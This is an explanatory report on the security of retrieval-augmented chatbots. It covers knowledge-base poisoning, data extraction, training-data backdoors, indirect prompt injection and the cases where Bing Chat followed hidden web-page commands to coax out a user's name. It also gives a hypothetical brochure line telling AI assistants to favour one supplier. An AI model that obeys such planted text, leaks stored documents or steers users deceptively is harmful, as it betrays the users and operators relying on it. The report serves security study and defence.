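# Security risks of chatbots personalised by retrieval instead of fine-tuning

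## How a retrieval chatbot works and where outsiders can reach it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adapts a chatbot to a particular set of documents without changing its language model. When a user asks a question, the software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A closed model, by contrast, answers only from the conversation and its weights (the numbers set by training), while fine-tuning alters those weights by further training. Researchers introduced RAG in 2020, and developers now use it for customer-service bots, search engines that reply in prose, and assistants that answer from a company's files or one person's email.

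A retrieval chatbot draws on a store of documents, which developers call the knowledge base. Outsiders who can add a document to this store may be able to steer the chatbot's answers. Even if they can only ask questions, they may be able to extract documents that the operator, the organisation running the chatbot, meant to keep private.

### Why developers choose retrieval

The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that RAG has become the default pattern for companies whose chatbots must answer from documents that the model's vendor never trained on. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 practitioners at firms ranging from hotel software to banking. Several liked that RAG let them add or update company information at any time, whereas fine-tuning is more static and takes more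 resources. One pointed out that a firm can switch to a better model later without retraining. Five expected fewer invented answers, because the model works from retrieved text. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own network, and 12 of the 13 rated their systems as short of large-scale deployment, so these views reflect early adopters' hopes as much as their results.

Retrieval is very cheap to set up. In *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) compared it with fine-tuning on documents from the carmaker BMW, using prices from June 2025. Preparing text for search cost $0.10 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $27.50 per million tokens, plus $1.70 for every hour the adapted model stayed online. The car manuals came to 2,168 sections of about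 107 tokens each, so preparing them all for search would cost about two cents. Fine-tuning on the 13,936 question-and-answer pairs generated from the manuals would cost roughly $13, and hosting the model for a week would add $286.

Retrieval makes each request more expensive because the model has to process the retrieved passages every time. Sturm and colleagues still found it cheapest overall when they counted the time people spend checking answers and redoing wrong ones, because retrieval made the answers much more accurate.

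### From documents to embeddings

Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot how many unused holiday days carry over into next year. Most of the work needed to answer the question happens before the employee asks it.

The operator first collects documents such as the staff handbook, policy files and old support tickets. Software then splits each one into passages. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default of 800 tokens per passage, with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring passages, so a handbook chapter of 2,000 tokens becomes four passages. Because of the overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one passage normally appears whole in the next. Practitioners told Brehme and colleagues that small passages lose their context and that large ones give the model too much text.

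Next, a separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. An earlier version of OpenAI's file-search tool used 256 numbers per passage. Embeddings can find relevant passages that keyword matching misses. In an example from OpenAI, the question is when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but gets the highest similarity score, 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords but only 28% on meaning.

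### How the search picks its passages

When the employee's question comes in, the retriever, the component that selects passages, converts the question into an embedding too. It then compares that embedding with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows from a common origin:

cosine similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

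Two arrows score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, according to its *Embeddings FAQ*, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and the score is just the sum on top.

A toy case with two numbers per embedding shows the mechanism. Let the holiday question sit at (0.8, 0.6), and let the store hold three passages:

| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
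|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over rule | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Holiday request form | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| Parking policy | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

If the operator has set the retriever to return two passages, the model receives the carry-over rule and the request form. If someone then adds a fourth passage with the same embedding as the question, (0.8, 0.6), it scores 1.00 and ranks first. The carry-over rule drops to second, and the request form no longer reaches the model. The model's weights and the three original documents are unchanged. If the new passage gives a false number of days, the model receives two conflicting figures, with the false one ranked higher.

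Real attackers have to write text whose embedding is close enough to the target, because they cannot choose the embedding directly. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) needed an optimisation procedure to get one document retrieved whenever a question contained a chosen name.

Commercial search also has more steps than the toy example. OpenAI's file-search tool rewrites the question, breaks a complicated one into several searches, runs keyword and embedding searches together, and then reranks the results. It currently returns at most ten results by default, and a developer can raise that limit to 50. The extra steps change which passages are returned, but passages still compete for a limited number of places.

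### Assembling the context and answering

The software now builds the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: the operator's instructions, the question, the retrieved passages and any earlier messages. The passages usually make up most of it. In the GPT-4o set-up of Sturm and colleagues, the instructions took about 350 tokens, a question about the manuals took 19, and ten retrieved sections took around 1,070. Whoever wrote the manuals therefore wrote roughly three quarters of the input. The share was about nine tenths when the passages came from the company's vehicle-fault tickets, which are longer.

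The model writes its reply from this context. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* notes that retrieval makes reliability depend more on the search step, because a model that receives the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. This happens whether the passage is wrong by accident or because somebody planted it.

### Two trust boundaries

Outside text enters the system at two points, which *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) calls trust boundaries. One is where outside documents enter the store. An attacker may have written any of them, and each one stays until somebody removes it. Even then, OpenAI warns developers that search results may briefly include content from a deleted file.

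The other boundary is where retrieved passages enter the context. Text from the database then joins the operator's instructions in the model's input and can directly influence the output. This makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, the model follows instructions hidden in content as if the user or operator had given them.

An operator can check documents when they enter the store and check retrieved text when it enters the context, but neither check is a good substitute for the other. When a document enters the store, the operator doesn't know which questions will retrieve it. The question is known by the time text enters the context, but that text may be an 800-token fragment with little sign of who wrote it.

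The store's exposure depends on who supplies the documents. Nouyep and colleagues distinguish internal sources, authenticated contributors and open ingestion, where anyone can supply material. In their catalogue of 41 risks, restricting a system to internal sources makes four less likely, including poisoning of the store, but eliminates none. Forty of the 41 risks apply to their worked example, an online shop's search engine with open ingestion, public access, conversational memory and a cloud-hosted model that handles images as well as text.

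Security engineers sort the resulting harms into failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The holiday chatbot fails on confidentiality if it shows the employee a colleague's sickness record, on integrity if it gives the wrong number of days because someone tampered with a document, and on availability if a planted text makes it refuse every question about leave. Most of the risks that Nouyep and colleagues catalogue concern integrity (20) or confidentiality (17), and only one concerns availability alone. This imbalance may reflect what researchers have chosen to study more than what an attacker could do. Chaudhari and colleagues got refusals, biased answers and leaked passages from the same kind of planted document.

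### Four attack surfaces

Hostile text enters at the two boundaries, but some attackers never write a document. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works and divides the pipeline into four attack surfaces, according to where the attacker first acts.

The earliest point an outsider can reach is the stored content. The attacker plants or alters documents before any search, as with the fourth passage in the toy example. Researchers call this knowledge-base poisoning, and its effect can persist across many users and questions.

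An attacker can also interfere with retrieval without changing the documents. Some methods add words to the question to shift its embedding. If the holiday question moved from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), the parking policy would score 0.80 and the request form 0.60, so the two would swap places in the ranking. Other methods tamper with the retriever so that a particular word reliably brings up the attacker's text. These methods require access to somebody else's question or to the embedding model, which an ordinary outsider often lacks.

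The retrieved context is the attack surface where passages act as commands. The attacker wants the model to follow instructions in a passage, whereas a poisoner may only want it to treat the passage as fact. This surface is hard to separate from stored content, since a hidden command must be stored somewhere before the retriever can find it. Xu and colleagues classify such cases by where the attacker first intervenes, so a command planted in a company's document store counts as an attack on stored content, even though the damage happens in the context.

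Extraction attacks take information out of the document store. The attacker asks the chatbot questions and collects the answers, which may contain whole passages or just enough to work out whether a particular document is in the store. Researchers call the second kind membership inference. An account on the chatbot can be enough for extraction, without write access to the store.

Plenty of things can go wrong with a language model that have nothing to do with retrieval, and Xu and colleagues offer a test for telling them apart. A risk belongs to retrieval if it meets any one of three conditions:

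- external knowledge carries the threat;
- external knowledge opens a way in that does not exist when a person simply types to a model;
- external knowledge makes an existing threat materially worse, by making it last longer, spread more easily or reach more people.

A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training) falls outside the test when a user types it, but inside when the chatbot retrieves the same words from a web page for somebody else. Likewise, reciting a personnel file from the chatbot's store is a retrieval problem, but reciting text from the model's training data is not. The third condition is the least precise because "materially" leaves room for argument. A generous reader could include almost any weakness of language models on the ground that retrieval lets it affect more people.

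### Who can write to a store, and who can read it

How much these surfaces matter in a given product depends largely on what kind of store sits behind it.

| Knowledge base | Who can write to it | Who can read it through the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Personal files | The owner, and anyone whose file lands on the device | The owner |
| Company store | Employees, and outside senders if it includes mailboxes | Employees, each within existing permissions |
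| Open web | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Everyone |
| Persistent memory | The assistant, drawing on the user's chats, files and linked apps | The same user, in later conversations |

Outsiders can plant documents in a chatbot that answers from one person's files, even if only that person can question it. Chaudhari and colleagues studied Chat with RTX, a program from the chipmaker Nvidia that answers from the files on a user's own computer, and listed ordinary ways for a stranger to get one document onto the machine: spam, targeted phishing emails, and web pages that trigger a download. The attacker does not need to control the computer or know what else is on it. Reading the files is harder because the answers go to the owner, so the attacker has to get the chatbot to send the contents out, for instance through an email tool that it can operate.

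Many people can legitimately add text to a company's data store, and many people with different access rights read from it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, draws on documents, emails, calendars, chats, meetings and contacts, and Microsoft limits each user's results to material they already have permission to view. According to Microsoft's description of the underlying index, a new file on a site that two or more people can open is added within a day, and an edit to an indexed document takes effect immediately. Restricting what each reader can see takes continual work in any such system. Five of the 13 practitioners whom Brehme and colleagues interviewed named access management as a difficulty, including keeping one project's data out of another's answers.

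Anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to the company's store by sending a message. In June 2026 Microsoft began a public preview of a rule that administrators can set to stop Copilot from processing email from outside senders, with general release delayed from January to June 2027. The rule checks the sender's domain against the organisation's own list and covers both new messages and those already in the mailbox, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026). An outside message that a colleague forwards would presumably still be processed, because the forwarded copy comes from an internal address. The rule also makes Copilot less useful, since much of what people want from an email assistant concerns mail from customers and suppliers.

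Anyone can publish on the open web, so an attacker can host a page or edit a Wikipedia article and wait for a retriever to pick it up. These pages are already public, so the confidentiality risk is mainly to the other data the assistant holds when it retrieves them. Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for example, can send search queries to Bing to support its answers, and Bing handles data under different terms from the rest of the service. An assistant may therefore combine pages that anyone can write with documents that very few people may read, which is more dangerous than using either kind of text alone.

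Persistent memory, the notes an assistant stores about a user and retrieves in later conversations, differs from the other sources because the assistant writes much of it. When OpenAI launched the feature in ChatGPT in April 2024, the chatbot saved a note only when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember a travel date. Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled notes from past conversations without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the more capable version that began rolling out in June 2026.

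Depending on plan and region, these memories can draw on uploaded files and linked apps such as Gmail as well as the user's own words, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A stranger's email could therefore, at least in principle, contribute to a note that affects answers weeks later. Such a note may be hard to trace because the list of sources that ChatGPT shows under an answer can be incomplete. Deleting the conversation that produced a saved memory may not delete the memory.

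## From 2020: retrieval as the safer alternative to retraining

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced its method to make language models more accurate, and did not state security as an aim. It addressed three faults of closed models: people cannot easily update what the models know, see where an answer came from, or stop them from making things up. The method kept the knowledge in documents outside the model. This also looked like a good way to protect private information, especially after other researchers showed that models can repeat their training data word for word.

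### Knowledge that people can read and edit

Lewis and colleagues connected BART, a language model with 400 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to an index of Wikipedia with 21 million 100-word passages. They called this memory "human-readable", since anyone can read the passages the model received, and "human-writable", since an editor can change what the system knows by changing the text. The retriever and the model still had to be trained together once, but after that the operator could update the knowledge without further training.

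"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" (2020) showed that swapping the documents a model retrieves from can update its answers without changing its weights. The test used 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The researchers built one index from each date's Wikipedia and asked the same model who held each office. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%.

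Retrieval also improved answers. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system got 44.5% right, against 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters and without retrieval. When people compared 452 pairs of generated quiz clues, they judged the retrieval version more factual in 43% of cases and plain BART more factual in 7%.

In the test with the world leaders, the model rarely used its own knowledge to correct an outdated index, so anyone who controlled the index could determine most of the answers.

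### What models repeat from their training

Later in 2020, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* provided strong evidence against keeping private knowledge in weights. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web text. They generated a large amount of text from the model and selected passages to which it gave suspiciously high probability compared with a reference, such as a second model. More than 600 of the 1,800 selected passages were verbatim training text, and the share reached 67% with the best combination of methods. One output contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

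Many researchers had expected large models to memorise little of their training text. They associated memorisation with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training text than on new text, and GPT-2 showed little overfitting. Carlini and colleagues found that a model can memorise particular passages, including some that appeared in only one training document, even when it does about as well on new text, on average, as on its training text. Larger models memorised more.

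According to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), the attack verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. But a company that fine-tunes a model on its own files faces a greater risk than this figure suggests. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining and often goes through it several times, which leaves a much stronger trace of each document.

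*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tested whether two small models would reveal phone numbers from their fine-tuning data when an attacker supplied the text that came before each number. Llama-3.2-1B completed 33.5% of the numbers that had appeared only once, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B completed 44.8%. Qwen completed over 94% of those that had appeared five times. Few real attackers would know the preceding text exactly, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to what a typical attack would extract.

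### Deleting, tracing and restricting a document

If a former customer asks a company to erase a complaint, the operator of a retrieval-based chatbot can delete it from the store, and later searches will not return it. A fine-tuned model has no such entry to delete. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) notes that knowledge compressed into weights can no longer be written to directly, so revising a fact means retraining or rebuilding.

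Retraining can be inexpensive, as the BMW example from Sturm and colleagues showed. The larger burden is repeating it for every deletion and checking each new model. According to *MeMo* (2026), training on new material can damage a model's earlier knowledge and its safety training.

Retrieval also makes errors easier to trace. If the chatbot gives a wrong refund period, the operator can look at the retrieved passages and correct the one that caused the error. With a fine-tuned model, the operator may have to search the whole training set for a likely cause.

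Retrieval also lets the operator limit each reader to permitted files, as Microsoft does with Copilot. A fine-tuned model uses the same weights for everyone. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an employee who can question a model fine-tuned on files he is not allowed to read, and so extract their contents. The paper says that training one model on several departments' data "flattens internal data silos". The company could train a separate model for each group of readers, but that soon becomes impractical where access rights differ from person to person.

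The case for retrieval is good, and later research has not overturned it. Retrieval lets the operator delete, trace and restrict text, but somebody still has to do it. The text also passes through more places where it can leak. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, distinguishes four kinds of leakage from data moving through the pipeline and a fifth from what users type.

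### A corpus with no hostile authors

Early designers largely assumed that the documents were trustworthy. Lewis and colleagues, following two earlier retrieval projects, used a single copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Volunteers had written it for human readers before the system existed, and nobody could add a page during the experiments, see how the answers changed and try again.

The paper warns that Wikipedia, or any other source, "will probably never be entirely factual and completely devoid of bias", and that people could use the system to produce spam or fake news. These risks come from honest mistakes in the source or from misuse by the system's own user. The paper's discussion of risks does not mention anyone writing a passage to mislead other people's chatbots.

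That omission was reasonable for an experiment on a fixed copy of an encyclopedia. It became a problem when developers kept the design but replaced the encyclopedia with mailboxes, shared folders and the live web, because an editable memory is an advantage only while the operator decides who can edit it.

### Measuring leaks from the store and from the weights

*The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of the privacy argument, and its results were mixed. It measured how retrieval affects the privacy of both the documents in the store and the model's training text.

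Researchers tested whether stored documents could leak by building chatbots on two collections, about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. An attacker who could only send questions tried to make the chatbots repeat the text they retrieved. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the Enron emails, 116 of 250 untargeted prompts produced at least 20 consecutive tokens copied from an email. Of 250 prompts about particular diseases, 183 produced text copied from the medical conversations. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (2025) later reported extraction rates above 91% from collections covering a single subject.

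To test for leaks of training data, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose public training corpus includes the Enron emails. They sent it 5,000 prompts meant to draw out contact details. They also gave it the openings of 1,000 training texts and counted how often it closely reproduced the rest. They then repeated both tests with other text added to the prompt.

| Text added to the prompt | Email addresses from training | Phone numbers from training | Training texts reconstructed |
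|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 213 |
| 50 tokens of random noise | 62 | 17 | 211 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| Retrieved medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 34 |
| Retrieved emails from another source | 4 | 17 | 33 |

Retrieval almost stopped the model from giving out memorised email addresses. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model draws on the retrieved passages and so relies less on what it memorised. In the test in the last row, however, the model also gave out 65 phone numbers from the retrieved emails, so it disclosed 82 in total, three times as many as without retrieval.

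The protection for training data has since turned out to be weaker than it looked. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) ran a similar test with three larger models, using ten-turn conversations instead of the single questions used in 2024. They searched a Wikipedia index that contained none of the Enron contact details, and did not count as a leak any detail already in the model's input. Retrieval cut leakage by 74% to 83% when the software cleared the conversation after every turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the whole conversation, as chatbots normally do. Keeping just one previous turn brought leakage back to about the level of a full history.

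They also replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. With the history cleared, the random passages produced between 91% and 99.5% of the reduction achieved with the retrieved ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the model more text, whatever its subject. The 2024 experiment could not have shown this, because its noise control was only 50 tokens long. All three models lacked chat training, so a commercial assistant may behave differently. Still, an operator would be unwise to treat retrieval as a safeguard for training data.

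### The same documents, fine-tuned or retrieved

An operator deciding where to put company files needs a different comparison, between putting the same text in a model's weights and putting it in a retrieval store. Fu, Ni and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks*. They adapted Llama-2-7B both ways on two sets of general-knowledge questions, then tried seven membership inference attacks on each version.

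Retrieval lowered the attacks' success by nearly 10% on average, but success rates stayed above 50% in both designs. The choice of attacks may also have favoured retrieval. Most of the seven look for signs of memorisation, such as text that the model predicts unusually well. *MRMMIA* (2026) points out that a model never trains on the documents in its store, so attacks on retrieval work by getting the target document into the context and observing how the answer depends on it. A fairer comparison would use the best available attack against each design.

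Nouyep and colleagues write that retrieval "reshapes rather than reduces risk". That seems about right for leakage. Retrieval moves private text from the model's weights, where attackers recover it in fragments, to a store, where a badly protected chatbot may output it in full. But an operator can put access controls on a store, and has no comparable control over what a model has memorised.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

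One might expect retrieval to make a chatbot safer, since it ties answers to documents the operator has chosen. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested this in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, using 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions on subjects from malware to unlicensed legal advice. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was safe.

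Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B went from 0.3% to 9.2%, and from failures in seven categories of harm to failures in all 16. The obvious suspect was the documents, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The researchers separated those cases from the rest:

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
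|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The last three rows are the exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed fairly safe. Zephyr was so unsafe to begin with that retrieval made little difference. Gemma's good score is misleading because it was bad at the task, refusing 22% of harmless questions even though the answer was in the retrieved text.

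An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it turned a description of how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases the model ignored the instruction and added harmful material from its own knowledge that it would have withheld without the documents.

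The researchers suspect a common cause in safety training, which mostly teaches models to refuse harmful questions asked directly. A retrieval chatbot is instead instructed to read passages and summarise what is relevant. The model may treat a question that arrives with an ordinary encyclopedia article as a harmless research task and, once it starts answering, answer as helpfully as it can. Consistent with this, even one retrieved document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

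The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the researchers did not examine how the models work internally. One of their results does not fit it well. When they gave the models irrelevant documents with harmless questions, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, so it rarely used its own knowledge in that test. They say it may still do so once it judges a question safe to answer.

The results are also a limited guide to current products. The models date from 2024 or earlier, an automatic judge did the scoring, and the retriever matched keywords. Jailbreak prompts that the researchers had optimised against Llama-3-8B without retrieval mostly failed once documents were added, so retrieval did not weaken every defence. The baseline was the same model without retrieval, so the study does not show that fine-tuning would have been safer. *MeMo* notes that further training can also weaken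 safety training.

### Two hundred and fifty documents or one

None of these tests involved a malicious author, but much of the later work does. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that begin with planted or altered content. Poisoning also threatens models that use no retrieval, and a well-known result about training data allows a comparison.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. This backdoor was designed to make the models produce gibberish.

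Poisoning worked with 250 documents at every size of model, but not with 100. For the largest model, the poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attacker needed.

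With retrieval, a single poisoned document can be enough, as in the *Phantom* attack by Chaudhari and colleagues. The figures of one and 250 count different things, so retrieval is not necessarily 250 times easier to poison.

During training, a document affects later answers only by slightly changing the weights, and it takes many such changes for the model to link the trigger to the gibberish. A retrieved passage can affect an answer without changing the weights. It only has to be selected for the context, where the model treats it like any other passage. The two figures therefore measure different things, since 250 is the amount of repetition needed to train a habit into the model and one is the number of passages needed to put a claim in its context.

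Both attacks can still work after a large increase in clean data, for different reasons. In the training experiments, models learned the backdoor from about the same number of examples regardless of how much other text they were trained on. In retrieval, a million extra documents about parking don't change the ranking of a false passage about holidays, though several good new documents about holidays might push it out of the results.

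A backdoor in a widely used model could spread to every product built on it, and no operator could remove it by deleting a file. A planted passage affects only one store, and only the questions that retrieve it. It can start working as soon as the software has indexed it, whereas an attacker who poisons training data must wait for somebody to train a model on the text and hope that the backdoor survives any later training. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training after the poisoning. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

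The counts also don't show which attack is easier to carry out. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, though a developer may filter them out. Getting one file into a document store may require an insider if the store accepts only internal documents, or just a single message if it includes email. The attacks' goals also differ in difficulty. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents.

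### The three designs compared

A retrieval chatbot still runs on a trained model, so it has the weaknesses of a closed chatbot as well as those of the store it retrieves from. An operator who combines retrieval with fine-tuning takes on the risks in all three rows of the table.

| Chatbot | Who can write to its knowledge | Who can read it | How soon a change takes effect | How to undo a change |
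|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | The model's developer, and anyone whose text enters the training data | Any user, as far as the model repeats memorised text | When the developer releases a newly trained model | Retrain without the text; further clean training may only weaken the effect |
| Fine-tuned | Also anyone who supplies the operator's training examples | Any user of the adapted model, whatever their rights to the original files | After the next fine-tuning run | Discard the adapted model and fine-tune again without the text |
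| Retrieval | Also anyone who can add or edit a document in the store | Users whom the operator allows to retrieve the document, and attackers who get past those limits | Once the software has indexed the document, often within a day | Delete or correct the document, then look for copies and saved notes |

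## From 2023: retrieved text that the model obeys

Lewis and colleagues warned in 2020 that a chatbot's documents might contain errors or bias. In 2023, another group showed that a document can also contain instructions that the chatbot follows. These instructions can change what the chatbot does next, including which tools it uses and what it asks the user, whereas a false passage about refunds affects answers about refunds.

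### From typed commands to planted ones

People first exploited this weakness by typing instructions directly into the prompt. In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence that contained an order to write something else. The model followed the order, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and pointed out that developers built products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string.

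In those cases the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that retrieval lets someone who never uses the chatbot supply the text the model obeys, through a web page or an email. They named this indirect prompt injection.

To test it safely, they built mock chat applications on OpenAI models, including GPT-4. The applications could search, open web pages, send email, read an address book and save notes, but every tool returned content that the researchers had prepared.

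They also tested a real product, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open through a sidebar in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in pages on their own computer, in code comments that a reader would not see. This kept the attacks off the public web, but it also skipped the search step. The tests therefore show how Bing Chat handled hostile text on an open page, but not how easily an attacker could get Bing to find that text in a search.

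| System | What the planted text made it do |
|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Coax a user into giving their name, promote a fake gift card, misreport search results, leave out *The New York Times*, or stop giving useful answers |
| Mock applications | Email the planted text to the user's contacts, fetch new commands from a simulated attacker's server, or reload the instructions from saved notes in a later session |
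| GitHub Copilot, which suggests code | Change its suggestions, though the effect was much weaker in larger projects |

The planted text sometimes gave only a goal. In one test, the goal was to get the user's name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing a journalist asked Bing Chat about the weather, and it asked about plans for the next day, then about work, then whether the journalist wrote under a real name. Bing Chat normally ended a conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted one from a web page.

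Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacks were possible but reported no success rates, so their results do not establish how reliable the attacks were. They say their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

Greshake and colleagues also expected the attacks to work from public pages, and thought that email assistants could leak private data or spread hostile instructions from one mailbox to the next. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, so their evidence about email came only from mock applications. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that researchers got Copilot to leak data in 2025, using an outsider's email worded as if for its human reader. Greshake and colleagues also considered automated defamation through search chatbots plausible, but published no example.

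### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens. The software normally adds markers that label each part, for example as the user's message or as output from a tool such as web search. Developers train models to give these parts different authority, so that a tool's output informs the answer without directing it. But the markers are also tokens, and they don't stop any part of the sequence from influencing the reply.

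Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out how that influence travels. The model first converts each token to a list of numbers, and the list for "recommend" is the same whether the operator or a stranger wrote the word. As the model prepares its next token, it repeatedly updates its internal state with a weighted sum over the text so far:

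change in state = (weighted contributions from trusted tokens) + (weighted contributions from untrusted tokens)

Training determines how much weight the model gives each part of its input. A well-trained model may give a hostile passage very little weight when deciding whether to send an email, but nothing in the design guarantees that the weight will be zero. An operator wouldn't want it to be zero for every purpose, because the model has to read the passage to answer from it.

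Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect which role a model assigns to text. They put the same web text inside five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal state. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked real users' messages to chatbots as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still rated the text 76% to 88% likely to be a user's, and at most 20% likely to be a tool's.

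This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make a model leak a file, the success rate was 2% for the planted commands that the model registered least strongly as a user's words and 70% for those it registered most strongly.

A model can make this mistake without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friendly email that asks its recipient to send a confirmation. The user wanted only a summary, but the model issued the command to send the reply.

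They measured the problem by adding a harmless question to a task, such as what to call a group of crows. They tested each question in two places: among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and in the text to be processed, where the model should not. If the output contained "murder", the word for a group of crows, the model had answered the question.

separation score = (tests answered among the instructions but not in the text) / (tests answered among the instructions)

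A model that always kept the two apart would score 1. On 9,160 such tests, none of the models they tried achieved high separation.

### A supplier's brochure

Suppose a buyer asks a company's chatbot which of three suppliers offers the best terms on office chairs. The chatbot's document store holds a brochure from each. The brochure from one supplier, Northfield, gives true prices and delivery times but also includes a request that AI assistants recommend Northfield first.

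The passage containing the added sentence is mostly about chairs, so the retriever selects it as relevant. If neighbouring passages overlap, the model might receive the sentence twice.

The context now contains the operator's instruction to compare suppliers on price and delivery, and the brochure's instruction to put Northfield first. The model may ignore the brochure's instruction or point it out to the buyer. Or it may rank Northfield first and cite the firm's fast delivery as the reason.

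In that last case, the buyer sees a sensible explanation with a link to a genuine document. Nobody has broken into the company's systems and every fact in the answer is true, so the only clue may be that a cheaper rival appears lower down the list.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Programmers had met a similar problem in SQL, the language that many programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the visitor enters a user name followed by a command to delete a table, the database may run the command.

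Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder where the user name belongs, and supplies the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value, whatever characters it contains.

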